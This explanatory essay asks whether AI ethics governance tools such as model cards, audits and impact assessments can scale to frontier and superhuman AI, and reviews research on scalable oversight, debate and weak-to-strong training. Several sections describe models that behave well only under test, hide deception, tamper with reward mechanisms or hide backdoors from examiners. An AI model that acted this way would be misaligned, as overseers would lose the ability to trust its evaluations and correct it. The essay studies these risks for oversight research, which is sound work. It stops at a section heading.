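# Can AI Ethics Governance Tools Scale to Frontier and Superhuman AI?

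## What are the AI ethics governance tools, and what does each ask people to judge?

AI ethics governance tools are documents, procedures and legal rights that help people examine an AI system and hold its makers or users to account. They include datasheets for datasets, model cards, algorithmic audits, impact assessments, participatory design, and rights to an explanation and to contest a decision. Some began well before modern AI. Scandinavian trade unions took up participatory design in the 1970s, and impact assessments come from American environmental law of about the same time. The versions that AI researchers now cite mostly date from 2018, when the systems causing concern were face analysis software, criminal risk scores and automated hiring.

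All of these tools rely on a person to examine something and judge it, such as a buyer reading error rates or a claimant reading the reasons for a refusal.

### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for datasets used to train machine learning models. A model is unlikely to work well in a setting that its training data do not resemble, and a developer using someone else's dataset often has no way to notice the mismatch.

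A datasheet consists of written answers to questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators read all the questions before they collect any data, then answer them stage by stage. They explain, for example, whether the data are a sample of a larger set, whether the people in the data consented, and whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process because they wanted creators to reflect on their work and perhaps change it. When they tested drafts with product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions across the other stages.

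A datasheet is mainly for people deciding whether to use a dataset, who must judge whether it suits their task. Gebru and colleagues think that datasheets could also increase transparency and accountability, reduce unwanted bias and make results easier to reproduce. But they write that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that the dataset's creators cannot foresee every use. The practice has lasted, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit a training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

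*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea from data to trained models. A model card is a one- or two-page record that the developer publishes with each release. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people, or lighting), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers should report results separately for each group of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court concluded that the company could not be discriminating against Black women because it hired both women and Black people, but the women it hired were white and the Black people it hired were men.

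The first example in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The developers intended it for fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles, and the card rules out using it to detect emotion. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A reader could decide from this that the program is good enough for finding happy moments in a photo album, where finding a smile matters more than confirming that there is none, but that it may be a poor choice for a diverse audience. The other example is a classifier for toxic comments, whose first version performed badly on text containing words like "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version did much better, which is a reason to write a new card for every release.

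Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wide readership, from engineers and policymakers to affected people who might use a card in seeking a remedy. They acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and recommended outside audits as a complement.

### Algorithmic audits and the Gender Shades study

In an algorithmic audit, someone inside or outside the organisation examines an AI system, or its maker, against a stated standard. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the best-known examples, tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified photographed faces as male or female.

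Existing test sets were of little use for the purpose because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The annotators judged sex from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and the photographs.

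As a single figure, accuracy ran from 87.9% for IBM to 93.7% for Microsoft, which a company might reasonably have advertised. The error rates by group, in per cent, look different:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
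| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set and accounted for at least 61% of each service's mistakes. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality matched the European portraits and members ranged widely in skin type. There, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one else. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim that skin colour itself was the cause, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

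Auditors rarely have conditions this good. The services did one task, with two possible answers. Anyone could check an answer against the portrait and the accompanying name, so the auditors didn't need access to the code or the training data, neither of which the companies had described. They could also sort the people into groups and count them. Auditors of hiring software compare groups in a similar way, using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

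Even so, Buolamwini and Gebru had to make judgement calls. They used the companies' two-way sex label, which they describe as reductionist. They also estimated skin type from photographs, without instruments, and merged the six types into two bands, partly to reduce the effect of small errors.

### Impact assessments

An audit normally needs a working system. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), published by the AI Now Institute in New York, proposes that scrutiny begin before a public agency commits to a system. The proposed assessment is modeled on the environmental impact statement, in which US federal agencies evaluate how a proposed action would affect the environment.

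Under Reisman and colleagues' proposal, the agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system" so that outsiders know which systems it covers. It then discloses the purpose, reach and timetable of each system, assesses the likely errors, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public can comment on all this before the agency makes its final decision. People can challenge an assessment they think is inadequate or a use they think is harmful, and the agency renews the assessment over time. European data protection law already had a similar procedure, but Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share those assessments with the public and that the law does not provide for review by outside researchers.

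They wanted the rule to cover gifts as well as purchases. Palantir, a data analysis company, had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a contract would have been. After journalists reported on it, the mayor's office declined to renew the agreement.

The assessor has to judge in advance whom the system will affect and how badly. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, adds that the firms that build the systems hold most of the knowledge needed to do this. Firms will therefore have some discretion over what an assessment contains, and the procedure cannot work without their cooperation.

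### Participatory design

Participatory design involves the people who will live with a system in designing it. It began in Scandinavian labour relations, where a national agreement gave unions rights to take part in decisions about new workplace technology. Researchers then had to work out how designers and workers could collaborate. The book *Bringing Design to Software* describes the Swedish project DEMOS, which ran in the second half of the 1970s with money from the Swedish Trade Union Federation. Computer scientists, sociologists, economists and engineers worked with union members, including workers at a locomotive repair shop.

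Those workers knew how to repair locomotives, so even without understanding programming they could judge whether a proposed system would help or get in the way. This kind of participation relies on participants being experts on their own work or lives.

### Rights to explanation and contest

The remaining tool is for individuals who have had a decision go against them. A right to explanation entitles them to the reasons for the decision. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed, which also requires an official or a court with the power to change it. Reisman and colleagues made such challenges the last element of their impact assessment, drawing on legal scholarship that goes back at least to Danielle Keats Citron's 2007 article on "technological due process". Discussions of a right to explanation usually refer to European data protection law, though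 legal scholars dispute how much it grants.

A benefits claimant might learn that a system refused her claim because her income was too high. She knows her income, so she can check whether the reason is true, and she can argue about whether it should count. A reviewer has to follow the same reasoning and be willing to overrule the system.

### The judgements side by side

| Tool | Who uses it | When | What that person must be able to see and judge |
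|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Dataset creators write it; people choosing data read it | Creators start before collection; readers consult it before using the data | What the data contain, how the creators gathered them and who is missing; whether they suit the task |
| Model card | The developer writes it; buyers, engineers, policymakers and affected people read it | At each release, and before adoption | The intended use and the errors for each group; whether the reader's own use matches, and whether those errors are tolerable there |
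| Algorithmic audit | Internal or external examiners | Usually once a system exists | The system's outputs or its maker's records; whether an output is wrong, and which group it concerns |
| Impact assessment | The organisation planning to use the system, with comments from the public and researchers | Before acquisition or use, with later renewals | The system's purpose and reach; whom it will affect, and how |
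| Participatory design | Workers or other future users, together with designers | During design | A plan or prototype; whether it fits work or a life they know well |
| Rights to explanation and contest | The affected person, then an official or court | After a decision | The reasons for the decision; whether they are true and good enough, and whether to reverse it |

### Who uses the tools, and whether outsiders check

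On paper, the tools assign work to a wide range of people. Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, examined whom the published tools actually involve. They collected 169 documents on AI ethics from 2016 to 2020 and kept the 39 that a practitioner could apply, discarding those that offered only principles or discussion. The 39 include datasheets, model cards and the impact assessment of Reisman and colleagues. Ayling and Chapman classed 16 as impact assessments, 16 as audits and seven as technical or design tools. They defined an impact assessment as a forecast made beforehand and an audit as an examination of something already under way, though many of the documents blur this distinction.

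Developers, delivery managers and quality-assurance staff apply most of the tools, and senior managers read the results. Users of the AI system help apply only two of the 39. All 16 impact assessments rely on a checklist or questionnaire. Only five include any process for public participation, and only one begins by studying conditions before the system is introduced, a common step in environmental assessment.

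Ayling and Chapman also found few outside checks, with an external element in only five tools (they write "of the 35", although they coded 39). Some of the five are registers or incident databases, which make information public. Only the standards from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, required verification by someone outside the organisation.

These figures describe what the tools' designers proposed, not how organisations behave, and the collection stopped in December 2020, before the European Union had proposed its AI Act. *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, by Wong, Madaio and Merrill, also supports the broad finding. It analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most of them concentrate on technical work with models and limit people without technical jobs to "raising concerns" or "providing input".

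Ayling and Chapman want external verification and a means of redress. Dotan (2021), in a summary also titled *Putting AI ethics to work*, asks whether audits modeled on financial ones would be enough, because an ethical evaluation depends on the values and perspectives of whoever carries it out. Gender Shades supports this concern. The US standards agency NIST had already tested gender classifiers in 2015, using country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Although NIST was an outside examiner, its test could not have found what Buolamwini and Gebru found.

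### General-purpose, frontier and superhuman systems

The smile detector and the gender classifiers each performed one task. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many tasks its developer never specified. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time.

A superhuman system outperforms the best human experts in some domain, but it can be useless in others, as a chess program can be at everything except chess. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, though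 this was a score on 43 set problems, not a contest with mathematicians. Neither result shows a system that is superhuman in nearly all domains.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study how to govern AI. Ethics researchers mostly ask whom existing systems harm and who holds power over them, using error rates by group, fieldwork, law and social science. Safety researchers mostly ask whether very capable systems could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They test models for dangerous capabilities, run experiments on how training shapes behaviour, and develop theory about systems that do not exist yet. The tools in the table belong to the ethics tradition. Some safety researchers doubt that people could still make the judgements in the table's last column about a system more capable than they are.

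## Why might these tools fail for highly capable systems?

Safety researchers who doubt the tools seldom spell out their reasoning in full. Put together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. An ethics governance tool works only if the people using it can correctly judge whether a system, or a use of it, is acceptable.
2. To judge correctly, they must know which uses to examine, be able to tell a good output from a bad one, see the system behave under examination as it behaves in use, and finish in time to act.
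3. With highly capable systems, people will lack at least one of these.
4. So the tools will not work for highly capable systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disputes it has to reject at least one premise. The prediction in step 3 covers four problems, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

### Four ways to fail

The developers of the smile detector knew what it was for, but some systems have too many uses for anyone to list. GPT-4 could write programs and play chess without specific training in either, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy notes in *On monitorability of AI* (2024). Chess ability is easy to check, but only if the people documenting the model think to test for it. Some researchers reply that smaller models already had weaker forms of such abilities. Yampolskiy answers that this does not help with abilities that nobody tests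 for. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same limit in AI audits, which mostly test against preset criteria and so find only failures that somebody anticipated.

Some outputs are too hard for the judge to evaluate. In a list of research directions, OpenAI asks readers to imagine a system that proposes a million lines of extremely complicated code in a programming language it invented. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows their instructions or is safe to run, even if it had a single purpose and they had unlimited time to review it. This is the only one of the four problems that requires a system to outperform its judges. If the judges are the best experts available, the system has to be superhuman, at least in programming.

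Some systems behave differently when they are being tested. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives the example of Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company had programmed engines to activate their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and that the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company because they could test cars on the road and could understand the cheating device. He doubts that either would help with an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to take power. The equivalent of a road test would be to give the system that chance, which nobody should do, and researchers may not be able to read its internals.

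A system can also act too fast, or too often, for people to review what it does. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, which has one use and is transparent but works too quickly for a human to supervise. Engineers instead program strict limits in advance, which they can do because they know the system and the conditions it will meet. They can't do this for a system whose uses nobody can list. In some cases, correcting errors later is enough, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

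Three of these problems could therefore defeat a tool today, with a system less capable than its examiners.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known version comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. It was worried about its own training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kinds they rate well. OpenAI expected this method to stop working on such systems because people cannot reliably rate what they cannot understand. A footnote adds that models might also learn to detect and undermine supervision during training, which is closer to the Volkswagen case.

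Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on that team, compares the future supervisors to first graders in charge of people with several doctorates. In *Superalignment*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series, he points out that developers already have to hire experts to rate outputs. Pay for this work has risen from a few dollars to around $100 an hour for the hardest science questions.

Aschenbrenner thinks supervision can still work after a system pulls ahead of its supervisors. Writing a paper takes him months or years, but he can tell whether someone else's is any good in a couple of hours, though catching fraud may take longer. He thinks a million lines of code are hard to review mainly because of their length, so an AI assistant that flags one suspicious line could help a human reviewer a lot. He is less optimistic about work that rests on ideas the reviewer lacks, as if a model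 invented quantum physics and the reviewer knew only Newtonian physics.

Karnofsky's essay is about why a successful safety test can mislead. He gives four reasons:

- The Lance Armstrong problem. The cyclist seemed clean because he hid his doping well. If researchers retrain a deceptive model and then catch fewer deceptions, they cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at hiding.
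- The King Lear problem. Lear's daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. A model may behave well while people can still modify it or shut it down, and differently once it could overpower them.
- The lab mice problem. The systems that researchers most need to study do not exist yet, so they have to work on weaker ones.
- The first contact problem. Nobody has experience of anything far more capable than humans, so methods that work on human-level systems may fail without warning.

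The Armstrong and Lear problems are both versions of the Volkswagen case, and neither requires a superhuman system. The first contact problem arises only with systems that are superhuman in nearly all domains. Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, and it has already eased. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour accordingly, so researchers can now study that behaviour directly.

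Manheim and Homewood question whether audits, management reviews and human sign-off would work for highly capable systems. They distinguish control, which prevents failures before or while a system runs, from oversight, which mostly means finding failures afterwards, repairing the damage and giving firms a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight works only if someone understands the system well enough to detect a failure. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first missed through tiredness, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them understands enough to recognise the mistake.

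Manheim and Homewood also list how each method can fail. Audits before release can miss failures that nobody anticipated, concentrate on whatever is easy to test, and fall behind as models improve. Management reviews may come too late or give way to internal pressure. People who approve a system's decisions one by one get bored, stop noticing alerts and lose their skills. Many of these problems predate modern AI, and Manheim and Homewood cite a 1983 paper on automation. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but they doubt that oversight or control is a viable way to reduce the risk from many proposed autonomous systems.

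### How much of this concerns the ethics tools

OpenAI, Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner wrote about training and testing models. Applying their argument to model cards, impact assessments or rights of appeal is an inference, and that inference is stronger for some tools than for others.

Training by human feedback is unusually sensitive to bad judgement because the raters' mistakes become part of the training signal, so a model can learn whatever fools them. A mistake on a model card doesn't affect what the model learns in this way. Some ethics tools also work without anyone knowing the right answer. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio for hiring software by counting, which is no harder if the software is very capable. Gender Shades needed the right answer for every photograph, and that kind of audit would be useless on the million lines of code. Karnofsky makes an exception for toxic language,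 a traditional concern of AI ethics, which he considers relatively straightforward to test for.

Yampolskiy comes closest to criticising an ethics tool by name. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses explanations, including those that regulators require, and argues that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included every fact and every weight would be useless to the applicant, while one that named only the two most important facts would be inaccurate because the other 98 contributed too. He generalises by arguing that a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant, and that, according to information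 theory, no method can shorten every possible string of data without loss.

This is a very high standard. As Yampolskiy notes, people cannot explain how they recognise faces, and they often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal doesn't need a complete account of the network, because she can work from the facts that counted against her, as the benefits claimant can. The theorem also doesn't show that mortgage decisions are among the things that cannot be shortened. And the example is about complexity rather than capability, since mortgage software could be this hard to explain and still make worse decisions than a loan officer.

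*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), which Manheim co-wrote, mentions ethics audits and model cards. It acknowledges a gap between principles and practice in AI ethics, but describes this gap as an even bigger problem for newer methods of auditing safety.

Several of the doubters also want audits. Six weeks before the Superalignment announcement, Sutskever, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to eventually need an international authority, modeled on the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects and require audits of them. They also wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but no audits for less capable models. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict all its capabilities, yet he calls inspections and audits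 essential for verifying AI treaties. These positions are compatible because an inspector can check how much computing power a company uses, or whether it followed its own security rules, without being able to judge the model's work.

### Holding experts to account without matching them

People routinely hold experts to account without having their skills, which casts doubt on the argument's assumption that people must understand what a system produces before they can judge it. Boards dismiss chief executives, courts decide malpractice claims, and patients can tell whether a treatment has relieved their pain. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) notes that society regulates people by comparing what they do with standards of conduct, without looking into their brains, and applies this to algorithms. One of its examples is a study by Latanya Sweeney, who showed from the advertisements themselves that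 web searches for names common among African Americans brought up ads suggesting an arrest record.

The comparison works well when a layperson can see the harm, the harm appears soon, and someone can correct it. Many of the harms that ethics tools check for meet these conditions, including wrongful refusals and skewed hiring.

Governance tools work less well where accountability depends on other experts. A patient who sues a surgeon relies on other surgeons to tell the court what a competent one would have done. A system that outperforms every human surgeon has no human peers, so the expert witness might have to be another AI system. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) similarly suggests having advanced AI agents evaluate whether other agents comply with the law, and concedes that this is neither trivial nor free of risk. Karnofsky worries that very capable systems might coordinate so well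 that using one to supervise another would be hopeless.

He also borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references, when some of the candidates are schemers. A real board is better placed because it has the candidates' records, can call on auditors and lawyers, and knows roughly what executives want. Whether people end up more like the board or the child depends partly on how much independent evidence they can get, not only on how clever the system is.

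Human accountability is also weaker than the comparison suggests. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times, and an investigation concluded that he had doped throughout his career only more than five years after his last win. Manheim and Homewood cite research by Cullen and Brennan, which found that company boards cannot manage control, monitoring and oversight all at once. Courts mostly act after harm has happened, which helps little if nobody can undo it.

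In some respects, AI systems are easier to monitor than human experts. Chan and colleagues point out that these systems leave extensive logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which would not be practical or acceptable with employees.

A related reply is that greater ability need not make a system's effects impossible for people to understand. Chess programs outperform every human player, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Yampolskiy gives a good example against his own conclusion. A superintelligent chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a much weaker player could check the moves one at a time. Yampolskiy would answer that other proofs may be too long or complex for anyone to follow.

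Few areas have the clear rules and quick results of chess. Running a million lines of code would show what they do in the cases tested, but not whether they contain a backdoor that opens later. Yampolskiy's *On monitorability of AI* describes work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinary classifier so well that an examiner with all of its code could not find it. Examiners can look for contradictions in a system's answers even if they do not know the right ones, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns that this fails when a model is consistently wrong.

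### The oversight gap

It is therefore hard to say that people either can or cannot judge a system. Chan and colleagues treat oversight as a matter of degree. Their definitions were written for AI systems that do AI research, but they also apply to ethics tools. An organisation has oversight of a process to the extent that it understands the process and uses that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the amount of oversight needed minus the amount achieved.

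Suppose a company's programmers produce 1,000 changes a week that need review, and reviewers check 600, leaving a gap of 400. If AI tools raise output to 5,000 changes and help reviewers check 2,000, the gap grows to 3,000 even though reviewers check far more than before. Actual oversight needs are harder to count because people disagree about how much oversight is enough, so Chan and colleagues focus on whether the need is rising or falling.

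The oversight a company achieves is different from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff and tools it has available. A company may have the capacity and decide not to use it because review costs money. The gap between the two can therefore be wide even for a system that the company's staff could easily have checked.

Automation could widen or narrow the gap. It could widen the gap if AI systems produce results that people struggle to understand, such as new kinds of mathematics, or if companies employ fewer researchers and those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Faster progress could also raise the stakes of each decision. But automation could free researchers to spend more time on review, and AI tools might do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people. More capable systems might also make fewer errors. Chan and colleagues compare this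 to high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements rather than predicting which effects will be strongest. One of these tracks the gap directly. A company would re-examine AI-produced work, such as code or analyses of experiments, and compare the share with defects at different levels of human review. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than the other ways they suggest to track oversight. It also depends on someone recognising the defects, so it would tend to undercount them in the work that reviewers understand least.

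Another of their proposals avoids part of that difficulty. Experimenters would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and record how often the company's checks caught the sabotage. They would know what the checks should have found because they gave the instruction, but they would not learn whether the system would attempt sabotage without being told to.

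## Can a less capable judge check a more capable system?

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. A proof that took a mathematician years may take colleagues a few weeks to follow. One failed test shows that a program has a bug, even if the tester could not have written the program.

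Checking is much harder when the evidence arrives late. Someone who takes pension advice may not learn for 30 years whether it was good, and to judge it sooner they would have to redo much of the adviser's work. Experts also miss evidence that is already there. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article about automating safety research, gives the example of a 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease that contained clear signs of fraud. The hypothesis it supported still guided the field for nearly 20 years.

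Being able to do a task doesn't guarantee being able to check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that the models could solve from scratch.

A judge can check a more capable system on some tasks, but on others it generally needs to match the system's ability. Research on scalable oversight tries to increase the number of tasks a less capable judge can check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Researchers can't score judges without knowing the right answers, so their experiments use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage, for example by hiding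 a text from them or by using a smaller AI model as the judge.

### Debate

The leading method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a typical experiment:

1. Researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two copies of an AI model.
2. Both copies write an argument for their answer.
3. Each copy reads the other's argument and writes a reply, usually for three rounds in total.
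4. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

An adviser working alone can leave out whatever weakens its case. In a debate, the opponent can point out the omission, so the judge doesn't need to know enough to notice it. Debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than to attack. If they are, models trained to win debates should end up telling the truth.

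Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and the judges could not, but a tool marked which quotations really came from it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The judges chose the right answer this often:

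| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the stories had scored 89% in earlier work, so debate was nearly as good as having the text. The human judges also had a fair sense of when they were right. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time.

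These judges were at a disadvantage because they lacked the text, though, not because they were less intelligent. Once they saw the right quotation, they could usually understand it. Khan and colleagues also point out that, without the quotation tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with weaker AI models rather than people as judges. Debate beat the lone adviser on every type of task, but a fairer comparison is with the judge answering alone. By that comparison, debate helped all but the weakest judge on the tasks with a hidden text. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 a little, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest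 judge do worse.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. The weak judge was as easily convinced when the adviser chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When a second model argued the other side, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

This also matters for training, since a model trained on human approval can learn whatever fools its raters. Khan and colleagues found something similar when they generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. More persuasive models made judges more accurate in debates, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single model advised them. Khan and colleagues did not retrain the models, but Kenton and colleagues cite a training experiment in which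 models that had learned to flatter went on to tamper with their reward mechanism. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning also discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work.

Newer work has not settled how much debate helps weak AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concluded that debate helps when a weaker model grades a stronger one's answers for training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in a different set-up.

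### Weak-to-strong training

Debate tries to improve the judge. Weak-to-strong training starts from a judge who makes mistakes and tries to get a good model anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI, where the team included Sutskever, Leike and Aschenbrenner. Since no superhuman model was available, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

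1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the larger model's best performance the student had recovered:

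share recovered = (student − small model) ÷ (best performance − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, the larger model at its best scores 90%, and the student scores 75%. The student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the small model, mistakes included, would score 60% and recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between that supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training to encourage confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor. Their explanation is that a large model has already learned, for example, what makes a film review positive, so the labels only need to show it which question to answer, and they can do that even if some are wrong.

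The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to training on human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary feedback training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The experiment may also be easier than the real problem. The larger models had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for superhuman work. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so more likely to copy them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that the main limits are the quality of the weak supervisor and what the training optimises. If the stronger model trains for too long on the weak supervisor's labels, it learns their errors.

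Even when weak-to-strong training works, it doesn't give an auditor or regulator a way to inspect the resulting model. Burns and colleagues could measure how much of the performance gap they had recovered only because they had the correct answers.

### When the judges are people

Early results with human judges were encouraging. Bowman and colleagues let people consult an unreliable chatbot on difficult questions, and people using the chatbot did substantially better than either the people or the chatbot alone.

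Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the result may reflect people answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy is more accurate than either the person or the chatbot alone, but it involves no checking, and its advantage shrinks as models answer more questions correctly.

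Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that most people know little about, such as surgery, contract law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In both studies, the AI was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions, and the participants knew it was right most of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the chatbot. They would have scored 75% if they had accepted all its answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which did not improve their accuracy overall. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong.

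The second study gave people a better chance. It paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, spending about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI tools. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to a later batch of participants, did not prevent this.

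Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because people who found support for any part of an answer became surer of all of it. Ten more people did the task without seeing an AI answer and scored 73%. Two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study and two did very badly, so the group is too small to show whether people do better without the AI. Experts thought that only about 40% of the questions suggested in the lists would help a non-expert.

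The bias can arise even before a judge sees an answer. Someone assessing a model's safety may already expect a capable model from a reputable company to pass. An auditor who reads the developer's model card before testing may have a similar expectation.

A 2026 experiment gives debate some support with human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, on questions whose answers the judges could not already know. The judges were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper also describes the benefit as carrying over to related subjects, where accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 there is no statistical evidence for that. The experiment compared the judges' answers with what they believed beforehand, whereas Recchia and colleagues had set a harder test,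 in which a method must beat simply showing people the answer and argument that a modern model prefers. In 2025 they knew of no published method that had passed this test with human judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the more basic worry that hearing both sides of a debate may not help if the truth and a sophisticated lie are both beyond the judge's reasoning. It proposes that models instead work through their disagreement together, as in mediation, on the theory that following the truth is the easiest way to resolve it. This leaves less for the judge to do, but people would have to trust that the theory is right.

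### Oversight as a contest between rated players

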